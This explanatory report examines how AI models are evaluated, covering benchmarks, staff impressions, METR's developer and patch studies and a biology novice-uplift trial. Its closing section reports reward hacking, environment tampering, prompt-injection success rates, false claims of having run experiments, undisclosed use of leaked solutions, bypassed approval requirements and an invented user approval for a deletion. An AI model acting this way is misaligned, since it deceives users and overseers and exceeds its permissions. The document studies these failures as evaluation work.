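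In one of them, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting techniques for graphics chips to another kind of chip. The model produced a long web page with interactive figures, but its central argument was irrelevant because the model had read the source code without checking which method the company's production models used. When the user later asked why another statement was true, the model worked through it again and conceded that the statement was wrong. The user then asked for a "triple-check", which found four more errors, including a function that didn't exist and a diagram with its stages in the wrong order. Near the end, the model mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished.

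The session lasted 38 turns, and the model made each correction only after the user asked for it. It could evidently get the right answer when asked the right question, so it might have scored well on a benchmark with those questions as separate items.

In the second failure, the model confidently gave two contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's software interface behaves, and one test call then proved the later one wrong. In the third, it had been speeding up a program and ran about 160 more experiments, most on unchanged code, to try to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best time, although its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58.

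Anthropic considers these cases broadly representative of recurring problems, and doubts that better prompting or more persistent feedback would generally solve them. Staff found them by searching internal problem reports for clear cases that were easy to share. Claude helped to find and summarise them, and people checked the results. The excerpts prove that such failures happen, but nobody counted the sessions that went well, so readers can't tell how often they happen and have only Anthropic's word that the cases are typical. A company that wants to show that its model falls short of a danger threshold also has a reason to look for failures. Readers can at least examine these excerpts, whereas for Mythos 5.1 the company described the weaknesses in general terms and quoted no examples.

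The second design is a section called "Impressions", in which staff describe what the model is like to work with. Some could leave it to work unattended on a programming task for many hours, which they could not do with earlier models. Others worked with it step by step and found it too slow. Several engineers said its mistakes had become subtler and took longer to find. Staff who keep the company's systems running said it often confused correlation with cause, and its reports usually attributed breakdowns to a single cause.

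Anthropic asks readers to treat the observations in this section as illustrations, not as evidence for or against the formal tests, and warns that even a confident statement may hold only for one setting and one person. This caution is right for anecdotes but seems too modest for some of the material. In one experiment, staff ran 200 conversations per model between two copies of the same model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of the conversations between copies of the older Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of Mythos Preview. This began as the sort of pattern people notice in passing, but counting the conversations produced a result that anyone with access to the models could repeat. The result still depends on the opening instruction, which told the models that they could act freely.

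### How far to trust the judges

The groups are nearly always small. The staff survey on Mythos Preview had 18 respondents, and Anthropic suspects that some would have lowered their estimates after discussing what the question meant, as happened with the previous model. METR interviewed one researcher about Mythos 5.1. The participants also aren't a random sample of users. Developers choose experts they know and can trust with a secret model, and people who enjoy working with a model probably have more to say about it.

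Employees are some of the best-informed judges of a new model, because they know earlier models well and can try it on real work, but they also have money and pride at stake. Some evidence suggests that their early enthusiasm runs too high. In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, staff made several claims that it had produced a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. The follow-up looked only at favourable claims, so it could not have found contributions that people had overlooked. METR also suspects that employees overestimated how much faster the model made them.

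First impressions can also be too negative. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke recalls that the mood at GPT-5's launch was very bad. Three months later, Goedecke considered it very strong for programming and preferred its offshoot GPT-5-Codex to all rivals. One engineer's change of mind doesn't prove that the later opinion was right, and GPT-5-Codex was not quite the model that had disappointed people at the launch. But Goedecke's explanation of why judging a model takes months is convincing. Quick trials use word puzzles and drawings, which have little to do with the work people want done. Real work is a better test, but it is slow because people have to understand a problem themselves before they can tell whether a solution is good.

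Goedecke also points out that it's hard to judge something better than oneself. A weak chess player loses to both a program from the early 1980s and a modern one, and can't tell how much stronger the modern one is. Human judges can therefore saturate much as benchmarks do, because once a model is clearly better than they are, they can't see further progress. Several testers of Mythos Preview found that it helped most in the fields they knew least, and one biologist who tested it suggested that they may have missed its errors there.

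In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) measured how much even well-qualified judges disagree. They recruited 47 specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 problems from their own experience and graded six models' answers. Two specialists graded each answer independently, without seeing the model's name. They scored it from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as reasoning, checked it against a checklist for that problem, and ranked all the answers by preference.

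Kendall's τ between the two specialists' rankings was 0.34 for preference, 0.35 for the general marks and 0.43 for the checklist. Ignoring ties, the specialists ordered about 67% of answer pairs the same way by preference and about 72% by checklist.

### Which remedies work

A checklist seems to help because it replaces a broad question, such as whether the reasoning is sound, with 5 to 10 narrow ones. The correlation between two graders rose from 0.29 with general marks to 0.52 with checklists. But a checklist covers only what its author thought of, so graders who stick to it lose the main advantage of a human judge. It makes sense to ask for comments as well, as Guo and colleagues did.

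Adding graders also helps. If the marks of two graders correlate at r, a standard formula from psychological testing gives the reliability of an average over k graders:

reliability = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With r at 0.29, the average of two graders' scores has a reliability of only 0.45, and it takes ten graders to reach 0.8. With r at 0.52, two graders reach 0.68 and four are enough for 0.8. The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. If they all favour long answers, for example, adding more graders like them won't remove that bias.

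Ranking models takes fewer graders than judging a single answer, because errors also average out over questions. Arnal and colleagues found that 100 problems were typically enough to separate each model from the next at the 1% significance level. The ten harshest and the ten most lenient graders produced almost the same order of models. However, grading six answers to one problem took about five hours, and the whole project took over 4,000 hours.

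An AI judge would be cheaper than specialists. Arnal and colleagues tried one, and its rankings agreed better with those of individual specialists (τ of 0.47 to 0.51) than the specialists' rankings did with each other. They dismiss this as a side effect of the judge's more extreme scores, which is doubtful because τ depends only on order, and stretching the scores doesn't change the order. But the judge did mark the best models higher than people did and the worst ones lower, which shows that an AI judge can rank models well and still exaggerate the gaps between them.

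Blind grading stops judges from favouring a famous name or their own employer. Neither the physics study nor the business study compared grades given with and without names, so it is unclear how much blinding helps. Judges can also recognise a system by its style, and NotebookLM's numbered lists of "perspectives" must have been easy to identify.

Blinding doesn't fix a flawed comparison either. In *EuroExec*, answers written by human experts met the standard on 92.4% of problems, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, met it on 56.9%. But the human answers covered only 33 of the 413 problems, and their writers had also written the problems and the checklists, so they knew what graders would look for. Each problem had also been rewritten, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model met no more than 60% of its checklist. People probably do have an advantage on such tasks, but we can't tell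 from this comparison how large it is.

Published transcripts let readers check an interpretation. Guo and colleagues printed one of NotebookLM's answers in full and marked the false statement and the outdated one, so any physicist can dispute their reading. The excerpts from Mythos Preview are harder to check because Anthropic summarised the tutorial session and removed some technical details. Even complete transcripts can mislead if the developer picks them. A random sample would be more convincing because readers could estimate how often problems occur.

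Outside judges have less reason to please the developer, but they need access. METR ran a few tests of its own on Mythos 5.1, and the model did worse than experts on the two tasks that demanded the most judgement and open-ended reasoning. This matched what the researcher had said in the interview. The tests were an especially valuable check because Anthropic supplied most of METR's other information.

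### Interviewing a model on one's own work

The management professor Ethan Mollick argues in One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* that an organisation should test a model the way it would interview a candidate for an important post, using the work the model will do. He thinks his favourite quick trials, such as asking for a picture of an otter on a plane, give an individual a decent feel for a model. For an organisation that will rely on a model's advice thousands of times, he recommends running realistic tasks several times each and having experts assess the results.

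In one small test, Mollick asked several models to rate the prospects of a deliberately dubious business, a company that delivers guacamole by drone. Each model rated it ten times on a scale of 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models. Grok and Microsoft Copilot rated the idea favourably, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower ratings. Mollick thought even the lower ratings were too high and would have given it 2 at most.

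The tester repeated this propensity test to reduce the effect of chance, and found a stable difference in how the models judge one idea, described in one way. The test can't establish which model gives the best advice, since the company doesn't exist and nobody knows how it would do. Ten runs on a single idea also can't distinguish a model that rates drone businesses highly from one that rates every proposal highly. To tell them apart, the tester would need a range of good and bad proposals, preferably old ones whose outcomes the organisation knows and the models could not have read about.

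A test can be useful without measuring intelligence or any other general ability. If a law firm gives three models the same 30 old contracts and its lawyers grade the results blind, the firm learns which model reads its kind of contract best, in its own software and with its own instructions. The result may not hold for another firm, or for the next version of the same model. One Useful Thing advises organisations to expect to repeat such tests several times a year.

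## Studies comparing benchmark scores with human judgement and real use

Most people choose a model based on published scores or what others say about it, without testing it properly on their own work. Several teams have checked how reliable such evidence is by comparing two kinds of it on the same models or tasks.

### Benchmarks and users' preferences

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, studied the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 2 is an older family of open models from Meta. They ran each model on 160 benchmarks, counting the subject sections of some large benchmarks separately. They also paid 2,104 people to compare the models' replies with those of GPT-3.5, in 11,291 single exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people judged each pair on a scale from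 1 to 7.

The conversations included factual and how-to questions, writing, reasoning and brainstorming, and in most categories the judges gave higher ratings to models with higher benchmark scores. There was no correlation for language assistance (making a sentence friendlier, for example) or for open question answering, which is odd because some of the benchmarks test open question answering. The correlation was negative for safety and for two sets of adversarial prompts, one about harmful replies and one about dishonest ones. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may go wrong more easily in these categories, or that safety benchmarks are not very good.

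A comparison of only four models provides weak evidence, however many people judge them. If two measures ranked four models at random, they would agree on the whole order one time in 24. The team compared 160 benchmarks with 55 human measures, which makes 8,800 pairs, so random rankings would produce about 370 perfect matches. The models also differ mainly in size, which can make otherwise unrelated measures correlate. Three dimensions are always enough to account for correlations across four models, so the team's finding that three were enough here does not support its conclusion that several separate factors affect performance.

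Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the judges' verdicts from about 150 benchmark scores. They fitted a linear formula to three of the models and used it to predict the results for the fourth. Most predictions came close. The team rightly warns against reading too much into this, because when the 34-billion-parameter model is the one left out, any guess between the results for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models will probably come close too.

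The study is decent evidence that a developer can use benchmarks to tell which model in a family people will prefer for ordinary chat. It helps little in comparing models from rival developers. People may also prefer a wrong answer because it is better written, which is a weakness of both this study and leaderboards based on user votes.

### Code that passes the tests

Open-source projects, whose code is public, routinely run automated tests to check whether code works and have people review whether it is fit to use. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the program.

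METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a comparison on 18 tasks from two such projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. METR gave them to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and checked its work with the tests that the human authors had written for their own solutions. The agent passed 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR also reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none that the projects could merge as they stood.

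Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, three broke formatting rules, two had other quality problems, and one got the main functionality wrong. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each one, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks from scratch.

Four patches is a very small sample. Even if maintainers would merge half of all patches that pass, they would reject all four about 6% of the time. METR also made these judgements itself, without the original authors, and both projects have stricter standards than much other software.

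For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, mixed with human patches and unlabelled. The benchmark's automatic tests had passed 265 of the AI patches. Patches by the oldest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed on 30 of the study's 95 tasks, and those by the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on 63.

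The human patches were 47 that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so even good patches often fail a second review. METR corrects for this:

adjusted rate = share of tasks with an accepted AI patch / 0.68

The adjusted rate allows for how often the maintainers turn down human patches, so a model whose patches they accept on 34% of tasks has an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points below. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

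The correction is uncertain because the 68% is based on 47 patches, which gives it a margin of error of about 13 points. The adjusted rate for the model in the example would be 62% if the true figure were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. Most of the 24-point gap would remain in either case.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches passed the tests without solving the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and some worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 was hardly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet at getting patches accepted, but fewer of its patches failed the tests and more fell short only on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse in quality.

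The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after comments. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. But METR also made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests. In the earlier study, 14 of the 15 patches had inadequate tests, which is probably one reason METR found none that could be merged.

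METR also found that acceptance rates rose more slowly than test scores, with a difference of about 10 points a year. The difference shrank to 4 points, with a large margin of error, when METR left out GPT-5, which had not been the best model on the benchmark at its release. These results are weak evidence that models are improving faster at passing tests than at writing acceptable code.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tests in open-source projects often check for one specific change, so they can fail a solution that works in a different way. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 tasks, and the tests had wrongly rejected a good patch on only one of them. The sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 15%, but even at that rate, wrongful rejections would offset only part of the gap.

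### Developers who thought they were faster

A patch that nobody would merge may still save time as a first draft. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saves time, with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI.

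Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's (2026) update on the trial.

The developers' impressions were wrong even about the direction of the effect. This is an easy mistake to make, because a developer does each task only once, with AI or without, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Anyone going by benchmark scores would also have wrongly expected AI to save at least some time, since the best models then could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour.

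METR thinks the faults in agents' patches help explain the slowdown, but they can't easily explain all of it. METR estimated that the 15 patches it reviewed, including those that failed the tests, would take an average of 42 minutes to fix. People had needed 1.3 hours for such tasks, so a developer who gave each task to the agent and fixed the result should have saved time. Either the estimates of repair time were too low, or the developers lost time in other ways, perhaps by writing instructions, waiting for answers and reading code they then threw away.

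METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time. The developers may therefore have had some ability to predict which tasks AI would speed up more.

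METR considers the new results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks for which AI was most useful, and METR thinks the true speedup is likely larger than its estimate. If tools keep improving, this problem will get worse, because even fewer people will agree to do half of their work without them.

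Records of finished work avoid this problem, but they have no comparison group. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at the company gets done, assuming the code is as good as before and no wordier. That assumption is doubtful, and others at METR disagree with the calculation.

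Epoch AI instead asked language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, for each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The estimates exceeded 24 hours for 8% of the days on which the 41 core contributors worked in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Neither study establishes the size of the speedup, but together with the later trial, they make it very unlikely that AI still slows experienced developers down.

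### Novices in a laboratory

People use biology benchmarks to judge whether AI could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. By early 2025 the scores looked alarming. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers who then tested novices in a real laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to work through tasks similar to the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used isn't known to cause disease. The researchers gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety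 filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2% of that group) succeeded at all three, compared with five people without AI (6.6%).

Participants who used AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones.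 Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Modest help with individual steps can easily go undetected when a trial counts only the people who finish. Suppose a job has five steps, and novices have an 80% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 10% chance of completing the fifth. About 4% of them will finish. If AI raises the chance on each of the first four steps to 95% but doesn't help with the fifth, about 8% will finish. In groups the size of those in the trial, about six people would finish instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

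The trial was too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out: 30 with a strong record in forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their forecasts were lower but still far too high, at 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The internet group's actual rate was 6.6%, and a true rise from that to about 12% would have had only a 36% chance of being statistically significant. The trial therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but a doubling of the success rate could have gone undetected.

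Models that beat experts on questions helped novices so little probably in part because experts wrote the questions. Unlike the specialists who do expert red teaming, beginners often don't know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong. Some of the work also depends on skill with the hands and eyes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for learning to handle cells without contaminating them.

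The models also made mistakes. In the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although people with AI sent in their first orders sooner, they were no more likely to order the right things. Poor use of the models may have contributed too, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use would probably not have closed the gap.

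The benchmark and trial results can both be correct. The benchmark questions test what a model knows when an expert asks, and the trial tests what a beginner can do with the model after four hours of training. It was a mistake to predict the second from the first. The trial also doesn't show that models lack dangerous knowledge, because a more skilled user might get much more help from them. It is also out of date as a guide to current models, because four new frontier models appeared while it was running and much stronger ones have followed.

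### Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1?

In September 2026, one of two Claude models scored higher on CoBench, an internal benchmark at Anthropic, but staff thought the other was better. CoBench gives a model the code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past moment in the company's history. The model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved, and a judge model compares its answer with the cause the engineers found.

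Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5 on the benchmark, but it seemed somewhat more useful for this kind of work to people at Anthropic. Anthropic suspects that the benchmark was at fault, possibly because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations on the same token budget.

This is plausible, because an engineer can tell a model that stops too early to carry on, while a fixed benchmark procedure doesn't allow that. It would be easy to check by making both models investigate for the same length of time and seeing whether their order changes. However, staff usually know which model they are using and may expect the newer one to be better. METR's first trial showed that sincere impressions can be very wrong, although comparing two models is easier than comparing work with and without AI, since people can try both models on similar problems in the same week.

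The benchmark seems slightly more likely to be at fault, but the evidence is thin and the difference small. Companies may also introduce bias by scrutinising surprising results more closely than expected ones. If Mythos 5.1 had scored above Opus 5, as people expected, they might not have looked at the length of its investigations. The disagreement didn't matter for judging whether Mythos 5.1 could replace Anthropic's research staff. Anthropic believes that a model able to do so would score at least 85% on CoBench, and neither model's result suggested that Mythos 5.1 had reached that level.

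### Which way the errors go

Benchmark scores and human judgements tend to agree when the differences between models are large. The bigger Llama 2 models generally did better on both, and maintainers accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in line with the models' test scores. The two measures disagree more often about closely matched models, such as GPT-5 and Opus 4, and about absolute levels, such as the share of real problems a model can solve or how much time it saves.

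The errors go in both directions:

| Evidence | Source of error | Likely effect on estimates of AI's usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests of code | They ignore quality and damage to other parts of the program | Too high |
| Automatic tests of code | They fail good solutions that work differently | Too low |
| Expert-written questions | Beginners don't know what to ask or which answers to doubt | Too high for beginners |
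| Developers' impressions | Nobody sees how long the same task would have taken the other way | Too high in early 2025 |
| Amount of code merged | Extra code may be wordier or less valuable | Too high |
| Trials with volunteers | Keen users stay away and hold back suitable tasks | Too low |
| Trials with beginners | Skilled users could get more out of the model | Too low for skilled users |

The sizes of these errors change as models and users improve. In early 2025, test scores and developers' opinions suggested that AI saved more time in programming than it did, but a year later the first trial's result understated the time saved.

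## Evidence about deception, cheating and other unsafe behaviour

The trials with programmers and novices measured how much a model helps people. Whether a model lies, cheats or oversteps its instructions depends on its propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* notes that the EU's code of practice for AI suggests considering propensities as well as capabilities, but propensities are harder to measure.

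### Why propensity is harder to measure

One genuine success can show that a model is able to do something, but a single answer isn't enough to show how it tends to behave, because that depends on who is asking, what is at stake, how long the conversation has run and what the model can access through its tools.

Tests of prompt injection show how much those circumstances matter. In these attacks, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email. The security firm Gray Swan let an attacking program try 200 times in each of 40 programming scenarios to make Fable 5.1 obey such an instruction. Anthropic reports that 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and that at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Gray Swan used a stronger attacker on the same scenarios, 56.87% succeeded. Neither figure describes Fable 5.1 alone. In the first test, safety software redirected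 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and no attack worked on the requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The worst case also matters more than the average. An agent that deletes a customer's records in one task out of 100,000 may well be more dangerous than one that forgets to mention a small change in 1% of its tasks, even though it fails far less often. A test of a few hundred tasks would almost certainly miss the deletions.

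A short calculation shows how little a clean record proves. If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate that we can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures over 10 million uses. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. Testers therefore choose situations in which failure is likely. This finds faults sooner, but the failure rate in such a test doesn't show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

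Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. This seldom helps it solve a problem that is otherwise too hard, but it can easily change how well it behaves.

### When the reward rises and conduct gets worse

Reward in reinforcement learning depends only on what the scoring rule detects. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what happens when the rule is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. They used a large reward model, a program trained to score answers, as the true standard, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then selected answers that the imitations scored highly, or trained a model to produce them. The imitation's score kept rising, while the true score rose, levelled off and eventually fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the gain in true quality was roughly

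R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection had moved from the original model's usual answers, and α and β are constants. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the whole gain is gone. A developer who watched only the imitation's score would see no sign of the decline.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training programme where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse in unrelated tests. For example, it was deceptive about its aims and sometimes tried to sabotage code for safety research.

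The reward curve showed that the model was getting better at satisfying the grader, but not that cheating was the reason or that the model's behaviour elsewhere had changed. The researchers could prevent most of the wider misconduct by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated and was rewarded for it, so two runs with similar reward curves could produce models that behaved very differently.

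Some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks presented a login screen without a password and rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic then built new tasks with login screens, and the model tried to guess the password in every run. In about 20% of runs, it also tampered with its environment in more serious ways. On a wider set of unfamiliar computer tasks, it cheated about 15% of the time.

Anthropic concludes that the behaviour had generalised from training. That is plausible, but all the production Claude models in the comparison also guessed every time, so we can't tell from these results how much the faulty tasks contributed. Finding out would require testing a model trained without them. Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks, found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible, and removed those from future training. It had originally checked the tasks with older models, which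 were not capable enough to find some of the cheats.

The reward also doesn't record failed attempts to cheat. Anthropic had another model look for episodes in which a model tried to get answers from outside the task's materials. On a large group of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. But on the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, every model tried to get outside answers in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end. Not every attempt is misconduct, since looking things up is acceptable in many settings.

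### A test of honesty

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The public version has 904 prompts, which keeps the margin of error to about 3 percentage points, but it is less clear what the score means.

Anthropic attributes the drop in Mythos 5.1's score to cases where the system prompt (standing instructions from the product's operator) contained an instruction to assert something false. The model complied when it judged that the falsehood would do little harm.

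In Anthropic's automated audit, however, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task or to invent the contents of a file. In 0.18% of training episodes on a shared set of tasks, its final report clearly contradicted what it had done, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. But when Anthropic tested it on programming tasks in which someone had left the solution among the files, Mythos 5.1 used the solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time, less often than Opus 5.

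Mythos 5.1 fairly readily writes falsehoods when instructed to, seldom lies outright about its work, and often fails to mention that it took an answer from elsewhere. MASK is a reasonable test of the first behaviour but a poor guide to whether an engineer can believe the model's report at the end of a task.

### A test of harmful requests

Anthropic also sends its models single requests that are harmful or clearly break its rules, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The score is the share of replies that don't help with the harm. The company runs the test once without a system prompt and once with the system prompt from claude.ai, its consumer website.

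| Model | No system prompt | With the claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1 ranks last without the system prompt, with bad replies making up 5.33% of its total. That share falls to 0.47% when the prompt is included, which practically ties the model for first. A business that builds a product on the model with its own instructions, or none, can't assume that the lower figure applies.

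The grading is deliberately strict, so the lower score doesn't mean that one reply in twenty was dangerous. In one case the model refused to name a dose of a drug for injection, but explained how to make injecting safer. The reply counted as a failure, although some health workers might have approved of it.

Scores also drop in longer conversations, where another model plays a user who gradually steers towards harm. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 handled 99.30% of single requests about suicide and self-harm safely, but responded appropriately throughout only 60% of conversations (±14 points). The claude.ai prompt raised this to 94%. The two tests have different grading rules, and a conversation gives the model more chances to fail.

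The test's results are best understood as describing a model in a particular product. They depend too much on the system prompt and the length of the conversation to show a fixed disposition, although the test covers enough topics and languages to measure more than the response to one wording.

### How an automated audit works

Fixed prompts can't follow up on an odd answer. In an automated behavioural audit, a second AI model does so, which makes it possible to explore thousands of situations. The version that Anthropic used on Mythos 5.1 works as follows:

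1. Staff write about 2,100 descriptions of situations, mostly by hand. Some are attempts at misuse, some give the model an opportunity to misbehave, and others are routine.
2. An investigator model acts out one of the situations. It writes the system prompt, plays the user, and either makes up the results of the tested model's tools or connects it to real software on an isolated computer. It can also go back and try a different approach.
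3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen qualities, on a scale that goes up to 10.
4. The company averages the scores from about 4,100 such sessions and compares them with those of other models.
5. People read a selection of transcripts. Across the whole assessment, experts reviewed several hundred.

When Anthropic released Opus 5, it called it its most aligned model on this audit. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 overall, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It was more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse, to believe users who claimed an authorisation it couldn't check, and to bypass a requirement for human approval. But it ignored explicit restrictions less often than earlier models.

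Claude models also did the investigating and judging, so they could have favoured other Claude models. When Anthropic audited Mythos Preview, it checked for this by running the audit once with Opus 4.6 in both roles and once with Mythos Preview itself. The detailed findings changed, but the comparisons between models were much the same. A smaller public version of the audit used judges from three developers, and an early version of Mythos Preview came at or near the top on safety there too. These checks make serious favouritism unlikely, though they can't rule out a fault that all the judges miss.

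Anthropic names seven blind spots in the audit of Mythos 5.1:

- The simulated situations differ from those in real use, and may unfold differently.
- Flaws in the isolated computers can give the test away.
- Few sessions are very long, although a model may misbehave only after many turns.
- The investigator plays any other AI agents, which may not reproduce how real groups of agents behave.
- Most sessions are in English.
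- The audit doesn't look for subtle misbehaviour after someone has broken through a model's safeguards.
- It includes few of the many possible situations in which a task is impossible without breaking out of the test environment.

Before publication, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of these findings with internal discussions. The model wrote that the draft was accurate but that its list of blind spots was incomplete, omitting, for example, the thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of sessions. The earlier calculation supports this. If the 4,100 sessions were ordinary uses, there would be about a two-in-three chance that a fault occurring once in 10,000 uses never appeared.

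### Reading the transcripts

A transcript can show how a model got its score. Mythos Preview set new records on several automated research tasks, and Anthropic checked all the transcripts for technical faults, refusals and cheating. It found two kinds of reward hacking it had not seen before in these tests. In a task to speed up a language model's training, Mythos Preview moved the work to an untimed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on them.

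Both would have looked like excellent research from the scores alone. Anthropic left the flagged runs out of the results, and people examined every top-scoring run. This makes the remaining records, such as a 52-fold speedup in training, much more believable.

Transcripts can also expose a false report. In a chat session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that one won decisively "in my runs". Someone reading only the reply might have believed this, but the full transcript showed that the model had no way to run code in that session. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and its output at that point described the passage as an invented account of an experiment. This suggests deception more than an honest mistake, although the translation may be wrong.

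### Monitoring real use

Anthropic runs automated checks on its staff's past use of its models. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs), Fable 5.1 worked around a restriction to finish a user's task. In one case it invented a quote in which a user approved a deletion. In fewer than 0.001% of completions, it tried to start other agents with too few permission checks. The checks found no openly malicious acts, deliberate underperformance in tests or long-term deception.

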